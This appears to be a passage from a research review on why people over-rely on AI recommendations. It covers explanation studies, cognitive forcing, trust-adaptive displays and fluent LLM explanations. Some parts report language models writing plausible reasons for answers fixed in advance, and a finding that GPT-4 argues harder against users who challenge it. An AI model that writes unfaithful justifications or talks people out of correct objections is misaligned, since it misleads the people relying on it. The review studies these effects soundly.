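An experiment at LMU Munich seems at first to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each subject's profession from five options, the same kind of task as in the earlier experiment on boredom. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw LIME highlights. The AI was wrong on five of the 19 biographies each person judged with its help.

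The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

where a is the share of people who chose the most popular profession. The score is 0 if everyone makes the same choice and 1 if the choices are spread evenly over the five professions. The 14 biographies that the AI got wrong ranged from 0.10 to 0.66.

People accepted more wrong answers as difficulty rose, with or without highlights. On the easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong answers than those who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people who saw them accepted slightly more. In the mazes, highlights helped only when the task was hard.

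The tasks in the two experiments are hard in different ways. A large maze takes more effort, but it has one definite solution, and a path either crosses a wall or doesn't. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one, but it fits two professions equally well. A highlight on the word "research" takes no effort to read, but it doesn't show whether the person is a professor or a physician. In terms of the checking rule, highlights in a large maze lower c and raise d, while on an ambiguous biography d stays low however little effort checking takes.

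This reading fits Fok and Weld's argument, but the Munich study supports it only moderately. The difference between easy and hard biographies was significant for accepting wrong answers (p = 0.039) but not for choosing the right profession (p = 0.118). When the researchers compared both groups with answers given without the AI, they found no significant difference between the groups at any level of difficulty. They had expected highlights to make no difference on easy biographies, where readers know the answer anyway. The suggestion that readers used their own answer to check the highlights is reasonable, but it was made after the result was known.

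### Explanations as signs of competence

People may also accept an explained recommendation because a system that gives reasons seems competent, in which case the content of the explanation would matter little. Fok and Weld cite earlier research in which explanations raised trust whatever their quality. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment as evidence that explaining can produce blind trust. The experiment used what psychologists call "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information.

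If the presence of an explanation is enough to persuade people, an explanation they don't use should still increase over-reliance. The written directions in the maze experiments come close to testing this, and people who had them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation. However, these people had learned how often the AI was right by practising with it, so they had less need to judge its competence from appearances. The bird experiment by Spitzer and colleagues also suggests that content matters, because experts kept their correct answers more often when the pictures didn't match the AI's wrong answer. An explanation may still impress people who know nothing else about a system, as is usual with a new tool.

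### Shifted responsibility

An officer who feels that the software made the decision has less reason to look for its mistakes. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested whether explanations encourage this feeling. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All of them had advice from an AI, and 102 also saw SHAP explanations of it. The model was 98% accurate in testing, so the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right on only half the cars. Across both groups, people switched from right to wrong an average of 1.0 times in twelve judgments, and from wrong to right 0.6 times.

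Afterwards, participants rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility for the outcome. The researchers estimated how strongly these ratings were linked to each other and to switching from a right choice to a wrong one.

| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Seeing explanations and rating the AI as transparent | 0.192 |
| Rating it as transparent and trusting its competence | 0.796 |
| Rating it as transparent and holding it responsible | 0.664 |
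| Trusting its competence and switching from right to wrong | 0.265 |
| Holding it responsible and switching from right to wrong | 0.327 |
| Rating it as transparent and switching from right to wrong, with trust and responsibility equal | −0.255 |

Perceived transparency is linked to abandoning right answers through trust (0.796 × 0.265 ≈ 0.21) and through shifted responsibility (0.664 × 0.327 ≈ 0.22). Subtracting transparency's direct benefit of 0.255 leaves a net link of about 0.17. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency directly helps people resist wrong advice, but harms them more through trust and shifted responsibility.

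The study's main weakness is that the researchers assigned only the explanations at random. Participants who saw explanations did not clearly differ from the others in how much they trusted the AI, how responsible they held it, or how often they abandoned a right answer. Seeing explanations had a correlation of about 0.10 with each of these, and with 200 people a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be distinguishable from chance. The strong correlations are between people's own ratings, or between ratings and earlier behaviour, and the causation could run the other way. Someone who has just followed the AI on ten cars out of twelve may accurately report that it was responsible for the outcome. Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation also linked errors to a belief that the aid had taken over responsibility, but only as a correlation.

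### Agreement as independent confirmation

The remaining account covers cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. Suppose the loan officer starts with even odds that an applicant will default. A credit report raises the odds to 7 to 3, a 70% chance. The applicant's employer then gives a good reference, which cuts the odds to a third of what they were. They should now be 7/3 × 1/3 = 7/9, a 44% chance of default, so she should grant the loan if she rejects only applicants whose chance of default is above 50%.

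Now the software recommends "reject", using only the same credit report, so its recommendation gives her no new evidence. If she treats it as separate evidence as strong as the report, she counts the report twice. She calculates the odds of default as 7/3 × 7/3 × 1/3 = 49/27, a 64% chance, and rejects the applicant.

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating overlapping information as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the benefit of AI help as the value of the information it adds to what the person knows, minus a penalty for misusing that information. A more accurate AI can therefore be less helpful if it mostly repeats what the person already knows. Under some conditions in the model, people do better without AI help.

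*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) describes a person by two numbers. One is her awareness that the AI's evidence overlaps with her own, from 0 (she treats the two as independent) to 1 (she fully allows for the overlap). The other is the weight she gives to the AI's information, where 1 is ideal. The model divides her lost accuracy into a part due to double counting the shared evidence and a part due to giving the AI too little weight.

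In November 2026, MIT announced a test, apparently of this model, that used questions on physics, mathematics and moral dilemmas. According to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), adjusting people's trust raised their joint performance with the AI by 2.6 percentage points, and participants tended to use its help too little. The gain came from changing how much weight people gave the AI, so it is not evidence that double counting leads them to accept wrong recommendations.

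There is better evidence that people look less closely once the AI agrees with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and decided again. They spent about 46% less time on the second decision when the AI agreed with their first. In one explanation, the researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with all of them on their first choice. But this student's case was the easiest in the set, and the researchers admit they hid the instruction too well.

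Spending less time on a recommendation that matches one's first choice can be sensible. People's first choices were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases. If their errors were independent, the AI would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where the two agreed and 41% of those where they disagreed. In that case, an officer with limited time should check the disagreements. But people and software often rely on the same evidence and so make the same mistakes, which makes the 16% estimate too low. An explanation could reveal this overlap by showing that the software relied on the same credit report as the officer, or it could make matters worse by repeating her own reasons.

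### Predictions that separate these accounts

All five accounts could be partly right. In the checking rule, an AI that looks competent or agrees with the officer lowers p, and handing over responsibility lowers V. But each also leads to a prediction that could help distinguish it from the others.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Putting the same information in an easier form reduces over-reliance | Confirmed in mazes |
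| Verifiability | If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, showing the path to one won't help, but showing the shortest paths to all three will | Fok and Weld proposed this test without running it |
| Sign of competence | An explanation with no useful content increases acceptance of wrong answers | Tedious written directions did not do so in mazes |
| Shifted responsibility | Telling people that they must answer for the decision reduces over-reliance, with the same display | Matschak and colleagues measured responsibility but did not vary it |
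| Agreement as confirmation | Telling people that the AI used the same evidence as they did makes them less certain after it agrees | The experiments above did not test this |

The effort account has the best support, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied effort and pay directly. But pay may affect more than effort, since people who stand to lose 50 cents may also feel more responsible for the answer. Raising pay on ambiguous cases would be a better test. If people accept wrong answers only to save effort, higher pay should make them more accurate, but if they can't verify the answer, it should make them slower and no more accurate. None of these experiments did this, although reviewing a loan file is more like judging an ambiguous biography than solving a maze.

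## Which interface designs make people check a recommendation?

If people accept wrong recommendations partly to save effort, a designer can make some of that effort compulsory. Cognitive forcing does this by adding an interface step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where it includes checklists, a pause before a diagnosis and a requirement that the doctor rule out an alternative. Other designs let users accept immediately but change what information appears on the screen or when it appears.

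### Decide first, wait or ask

Later studies of cognitive forcing build on a trial by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 crowd-workers photographs of meals. For each meal, people had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and recommended replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

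The AI's recommendation came with an explanation that listed four substitutes, with the estimated cut in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour for each. Two designs showed the recommendation and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI's confidence was low. The other three designs used cognitive forcing, each in a different way. People had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image, or click a button to see the recommendation. The researchers expected people to form their own answer in the meantime and then use the explanation to test it. Each participant tried two designs, with twelve scored meals in each, and some worked without the AI.

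| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Recommendation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI named | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both choices | – | 30% | 26% |

Over-reliance fell by 16 percentage points on the first choice and by 4 on the full decision, though the 4-point drop could be due to chance. People with no AI still did much better on these meals than people who had to think before accepting an AI's advice.

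Over all the meals, cognitive forcing made almost no difference. People removed the right ingredient in 57% of cases with it and 56% without it. They did better with it when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Each set had nine right recommendations and three wrong ones, so the averages imply that accuracy on the right ones fell from about 72% to about 67%. This is a rough estimate, and the fall may be due to chance, but a loss of 5 points on nine meals roughly cancels a gain of 19 points on three. A bank would benefit from such a design only if a wrong refusal does more harm than wrongly overruling the AI.

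The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the trial gives no reason to prefer deciding first to waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings were closer than this suggests. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their desire to use the system often at 3.62 with cognitive forcing and 3.78 without it, and their trust in it at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was significant, though people found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64). The stronger evidence for their conclusion is that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, but people who never noticed its mistakes also had less reason to dislike it.

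Users' dislike of a design matters more when they can stop using the product. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine and law to put up with some friction, but says consumers usually abandon systems that demand effort, even when the effort would help them.

Cognitive forcing may also help some people more than others. Participants answered four questions on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking), and the researchers split them at the median. With cognitive forcing, over-reliance on the first choice fell from 77% to 57% in the upper half. In the lower half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. The upper half also became significantly better at the full decision when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11%), but the lower half did not (from 3% to 6%).

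A gain that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the two gains differ. On the first choice, the gains were fairly close. When the AI was wrong, the share who removed the right ingredient rose by 21 points in the upper half, the people who enjoy thinking more, and by 17 points in the lower half. Ratings of trust and preference fell significantly with cognitive forcing in the upper half, but not in the lower.

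### When deciding first made things worse

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested the decide-first design by asking 298 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. About half the participants saw its suggestion immediately, and the others saw it only after answering on their own. Half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the suggestion.

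People who decided before seeing the suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw it immediately. The odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high (p = 0.001), so someone who would otherwise have accepted 40% of the wrong suggestions would accept about 51%. Explanations made no significant difference to this. People who decided first also took longer to complete the whole study, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

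Spillner and colleagues were surprised, because indifference might have led people with no real stake in the outcome to keep their first answer. They suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's view of it, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

The difference between the two tasks is a better clue. In the meal experiment, the photograph showed the food that the AI had missed, and about half of the people without AI help identified it. Someone who had already noticed rice on the plate had a good reason to reject advice that left it out. A student's record doesn't show the answer in this way. People's first predictions were right 67% of the time and the AI's were right 73% of the time, so when the two disagreed, even a careful person had little basis for choosing between them. Deciding first may help only when examining the case carefully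 would reveal the answer. The results with mazes and ambiguous biographies suggested the same about highlights.

The trials differ in other ways too. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who independently makes a mistake on a case the AI gets wrong will give the same answer as the AI, which counts as over-reliance in the study. With ten ingredients, a person's mistake often differs from the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues also pooled three designs and paid a bonus to the best performers, while Spillner and colleagues paid everyone £3.

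Earlier comparisons are inconclusive. Spillner and colleagues describe one in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and another in which deciding first improved performance. They point out that performance could have improved because people agreed more with an AI that was better than they were. They advise using the two-step version to study how users' judgement differs from the AI's, and perhaps giving real users the one-step version.

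### Questions and missing pieces

A question can direct the user's attention to a possible fault, whereas a wait or a button only forces a delay. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about AI plans, which list the steps a system proposes for carrying out a request. Their 214 participants did writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews, for which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Some had to answer short questions about the plan before they could decide whether the draft was ready to use.

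One group answered questions that asked them to identify the assumptions behind the plan. A plan for summarising reviews might, for example, rest on the assumption that every reviewer had bought the same version of the product. A second group answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both sets of questions and a fourth answered none. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental load. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two sets may be useless or even harmful.

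Users nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful. This may be because imagining a different plan is more interesting than examining the one on the screen, even though only examining that plan reveals that it is wrong. A company that chose between the two types of question by asking users which was more helpful would pick the less effective one.

Questions meant to prompt reflection do not always help. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions on meal planning for diabetes. People answered each question alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy, but AI-generated reflection questions and asking people to enter their own confidence did not. With only 18 people for each kind of support, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The paper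 also gives both a significant and a non-significant result for the same design, visual explanations, so it deserves little weight.

A designer can also leave out part of an explanation, so the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments on partial explanations. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links varied in length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone got a suggested solution with full, partial or no explanation.

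People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewer still with full explanations. Fuller explanations probably helped more because people could check answers in these tasks by adding up the lengths or looking at the spelling. If leaving out part of the explanation had itself made people think, partial explanations should have worked better than full ones. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more.

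### Help that depends on the user's trust

All these designs treat every user and every case alike. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead changed the display according to how much the person trusted the AI at that moment. Laypeople with a university degree answered two-option science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 cases. In each, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

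A first round suggested that doctors' trust in the AI might help predict when they would wrongly accept or reject its diagnoses. When the doctors disagreed with the AI and their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then added two kinds of explanation. If a person's last rating was below 5, the AI's next answer came with three or four sentences supporting it. If the rating was above 8, the person saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. A language model wrote both kinds in advance for every possible answer.

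The main outcome was total inappropriate reliance, which is the over-reliance rate (O) plus the under-reliance rate (U), counting only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

total inappropriate reliance = O + U = 1 − [(1 − U) − O]

The part in square brackets is how much more often a person accepts right advice than wrong advice. Someone who accepts advice at random has a total of 100%, however much of it they accept. A fall in the total therefore means people have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

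Supporting explanations cut this total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, depending on the task and on how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. Counter-explanations cut it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. The 38% reduction is the best result for low-trust moments only, and the effect over all cases was smaller. A further test replaced the simulated AI with a real language model and had 30 laypeople in each group.

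| Moments of low or high trust | Ordinary display | Display adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice (low trust) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice (high trust) | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Right final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

With the ordinary display, people in these moments accepted right advice only 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice. The adapted display raised that to 31.8 points.

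Showing the same explanations every time worked less well. Doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people read counter-explanations less closely when they appear every time.

Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, since anyone who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the AI's answer, with no explanation, reduced over-reliance among laypeople with high trust. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds before its answer did not help. A pause seems more useful when people already have a recommendation to think about.

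Moments of low trust are also hard to compare across groups, because the explanations may have changed later trust ratings. The people who reached a low rating with the adapted display may therefore have differed from those who reached one without it. The groups were small, with 20 doctors in each.

The method's practical weakness is that it needs to know the user's trust. In the experiments people reported it after every case, which few would do at work. The researchers therefore tried to infer it from the record of the session. One method updates an estimate τ after each case,

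τ(new) = r × (±1) + (1 − r) × τ(old)

where the AI scores +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how much the latest case counts. If r is 0.3 and the estimate starts at 0, two right answers raise it to 0.51, and one mistake brings it down to 0.06. This and four other methods predicted people's ratings poorly. In new sessions, the best had a correlation of 0.51 with reported trust. None was good at detecting moments of very low or very high trust, with scores no better than 0.5 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A bank would struggle even to try this method, since it requires knowing soon after each case whether the software was right.

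The design also raises an ethical question, because low trust is sometimes deserved, and a system that gives doubters only reasons to agree could lead them to drop a sound objection. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such a model of the user to manipulate people, and they want developers to tell users that the system is tracking their trust.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical proposal is to drop the recommendation. In evaluative AI, the person names the options she is considering and the system gives evidence for and against each. The loan officer might be inclined to accept an applicant. The system would list the steady income in favour and the three late payments against, then do the same for rejection and for a smaller loan. Without a recommendation to approve, she would have to weigh the evidence herself.

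Showing evidence without a recommendation should suit people who already reason by testing a hunch. But it also removes the main benefit of an accurate system, which is that people can do better by following its recommendations. If the officer is right about 60 applications in 100 and the software about 75, the evidence has to help her get 15 more right just to match the software. The software also still selects and orders the evidence, so it can mislead her without recommending anything. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, arguments for two answers made people less willing to follow an unsure AI but no more accurate, although those participants also saw a recommendation.

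*AI help me think but for myself* tested a related idea by having people make investment decisions with two systems. One gave recommendations, while the other, ExtendAI, built on the user's own reasons for a decision. ExtendAI fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommending system gave them more new ideas and took less mental effort. The results support starting from the user's reasoning, though a system that only builds on that reasoning may also build on the user's mistakes. The study did not fully test evaluative AI, which would also have to present the case for options the user had not favoured.

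### Second opinions, warnings and training

A second opinion, from a colleague or another program, can also supply an opposing view. Its value depends on whether its mistakes differ from those in the first opinion. Suppose two programs each judge 80 loan applications in 100 correctly and their errors are independent. They will both be right on 64 applications, both be wrong on 4 and disagree on 32. Those 32 contain 16 of the first program's 20 errors, so the officer can concentrate on checking those applications. If both programs learned from the same bank records, they will share many errors, and their disagreements will reveal fewer of the first program's mistakes.

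A program that always dissents gives no such signal, because it objects whether or not the recommendation is right. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments used counter-explanations of this kind. These can prompt a person to reconsider, but she has to judge for herself whether the recommendation is right.

General warnings are the easiest design to add and probably the weakest. The students in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation received such a warning and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. With a specific warning, people know what to check. In the apartment experiments, a note about a strange layout nearly removed the disadvantage of the transparent model. If a bank's tests show that its software often misjudges people who have recently moved from abroad, the bank could warn its officers about this. Such a warning covers only the weaknesses that the developers have found,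 and an officer who relies on it may look less closely at everyone else.

Training people before they use a system has had mixed results. In Skitka's second experiment, different kinds of training did not change how many events people missed. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which steps taken while making a decision improved diagnoses more than teaching people about their biases beforehand. Practice on old cases, including some that the software got wrong, might help more than a lecture because it would show the officer what the software's errors look like.

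### Costs and lasting effects

| Design | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Time or effort | Users' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first, wait or ask (meals) | Fell on the first choice | Probably rose a little | 30 seconds per case for the wait | More complex |
| Decide first (students) | Rose | Unclear | About 2.6 minutes more for the study | No overall change in trust |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Fell | Unclear | No added mental load | Less helpful than "what if" questions |
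| Partial explanations | Fell, but less than with full ones | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Supporting explanations at low trust | No rise large enough to cancel the benefit | Fell | At least 15 seconds when shown | Unclear |
| Counter-explanations at high trust | Fell | No rise large enough to cancel the benefit | Extra reading when shown | Unclear |
| Forced pause at high trust | Fell | No rise large enough to cancel the benefit | 10 seconds when used | Unclear |
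| AI that extends the user's reasons | Unclear, though outcomes were slightly better | Unclear | More mental effort | Fits their thinking, but gives fewer new ideas |

Very little is known about whether any of these effects last. Participants took 15 minutes on average in both Buçinca and colleagues' study and Spillner and colleagues' study. A loan officer may study the file during a 30-second wait in her first week, but read email instead by her third. The poor results of constant explanations suggest that people can get used to an intervention within a single session. When Zhang, Tong and colleagues spread a task over ten short sessions, over-reliance generally kept rising, but they did not test any forcing designs.

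A design can also have lasting benefits if it teaches people something they can use without it. Ghosh and colleagues mention earlier work in which partial explanations, or explanations that contrast the AI's choice with a plausible alternative, sometimes supported longer-term learning.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only on the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. With a 30-second wait on every file, an officer who handles forty files a day would spend 20 minutes waiting. Limiting the wait to the five least certain recommendations would cut that to two and a half minutes. Having fewer waits might also keep her from ignoring them. But the software would have to identify which of its recommendations are doubtful, and any mistake it made with high confidence would reach her without a wait.

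## What changes when the AI explains itself in fluent language?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. If the loan officer asks one to assess the application, she may get the reply, "Reject. Her debts equal two-thirds of her annual income, and three late payments in a year suggest that she is already struggling." If she asks why the bank should accept the same applicant, she may get the reply, "Accept. Her income is one and a half times her debts, and paying late three times is not the same as defaulting." Both replies use the same file, and neither misstates a fact.

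A language model needs only the recommendation and the file to write a paragraph supporting the recommendation. It doesn't have to run the bank's model, as a program must to produce SHAP bars or counterfactuals, though those can also mislead.

### Reasons written to order

To prepare an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took 12 factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) why the right answer was correct, and also why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a supporting paragraph every time, and these paragraphs resembled what it wrote when simply asked the question. Because the researchers had fixed the answer beforehand, the reasons in these paragraphs could not have produced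 it.

The AI's reasons can also change while its answer stays the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together. It correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that velocity includes direction and that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When told to sound sure, it used the same definition of velocity to support the answer.

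Both examples show that a model's stated reasons can be independent of how it reached its answer. They don't show how often this happens when nobody has told the model what answer or tone to give. A model that writes out its working before it answers may also use some of that text to reach the answer, but neither study tested this.

The officer can still check the facts in the paragraph against the file, but she can't tell from it whether the applicant's postcode influenced the recommendation. To find out, she would have to run the assessment again with a different postcode, several times if the model's answers vary. An AI agent's report on its own work also needs to be checked against evidence from outside the report.

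### How people respond to fluent explanations

Kim and colleagues showed 308 American adults responses from a fictional AI called Theta. Each person answered eight questions, and Theta was wrong on half of them. When the responses had no links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67% to 78% and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. (People agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.) The explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer, 65% said they would probably ask one if Theta had given no explanation, compared with 28% if it had.

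Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers can tell from the text alone whether a model's answer is right. They compared readers' estimates of the chance that an answer was right with the model's own confidence, which chatbots don't normally display. In the first round, 122 people each rated 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

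The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This would happen 50% of the time if confidence carried no information. It happened 75% to 78% of the time for the models' own confidence, but only 59% or 60% of the time for readers' confidence. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers. On the exam questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

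A second round with 179 new people varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", about nine words. People were more confident in the short explanations than in the bare answers, and most confident in the long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong with the long explanations (54%) than with the bare answers (57%). Kim and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer longer responses and that developers often train models on people's preferences, which would make long explanations the norm.

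Research on persuasion also suggests that the amount of text matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI was 4.1 percentage points more persuasive than coached elite debaters. The lead collapsed when the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds. Advising a loan officer is different from changing someone's opinion, but an officer with forty files to finish has the same difficulty keeping up with the text.

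A conversation lets the officer object, but that may not solve the problem. MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, who says that systems like GPT-4 try harder to persuade users who challenge them. If so, the officer could raise a correct objection and be talked out of it.

Some evidence also comes from people screening real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations from a language model improved the quality of the screeners' decisions. Adding a written explanation made them follow the advice more often, without improving the outcome.

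### Visual puzzles and legal arguments

Explanations did not always have this effect in three experiments with university students. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, first gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the image regions that had affected the answer. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

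The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups, four of which had AI help. Each student worked on ten puzzles, and for the groups with AI help, the researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students who read a language model's explanation rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one in 16.2% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option.

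With 20 students in each group and four errors per student, this is 13 recoveries out of 80 compared with 30 out of 80. The test across the four groups with AI help fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). The groups also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and written explanations, while DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle, supplied the answers and probabilities. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups either. The result is weak evidence that explanations hide errors, though it is a good reason to run a larger experiment with one model.

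The third experiment suggests the opposite. Eighty students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test with help from GPT-5, which again got six right.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
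| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read GPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The evidence on recovery is less certain because the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error.

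Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped here because the questions were also in words. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the passage, but has to translate a sentence about a visual pattern back into shapes. This fits the argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. The probabilities were also less useful in this experiment because GPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. But the task, the model and the quality of the explanations all changed between experiments, so it is unclear which mattered.

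Bansal and colleagues also used law school questions, with about five times as many people per group, and found no advantage for written arguments over confidence figures. The expert explanations in the table come from their study. GPT-5's explanations may have been better than the experts', or the GPT-5 result may not hold up with more people. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

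### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Most experiments on reliance make people choose an answer, although at work it is often better to say "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI affects people's use of this option in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

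Without AI, and with no money at stake, people declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI, they declined 1% to 6%. It made no difference whether people had to request the advice or saw it automatically.

The researchers had chosen questions that Step 3.5 Flash, the model in all five experiments, almost always got wrong. People with AI answered more questions but got only 9% right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100 on average, and people without it at 30.

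Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In one experiment, a reminder of these payments appeared with every question. People without AI got 27% of the questions right, got 32% wrong and declined 41%, losing about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right, got 76% wrong and declined 8%, losing about 6 cents per question. The payments made people with AI ask for advice less often and get more answers right, but most still answered when they would have done better to decline.

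Participants who followed the wrong advice may still have been delegating sensibly, because they had no way of knowing that the questions were a trap, and someone who has had good experiences with chatbots has reason to expect a right answer about a film. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that following the advice could not have been sensible delegation because the advice was wrong. The fall in right answers is stronger evidence of harm, because it means that some people gave up an answer they knew or could have worked out. We don't know whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, though this would do less damage in that case.

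*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people, that varied whether the AI was right. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

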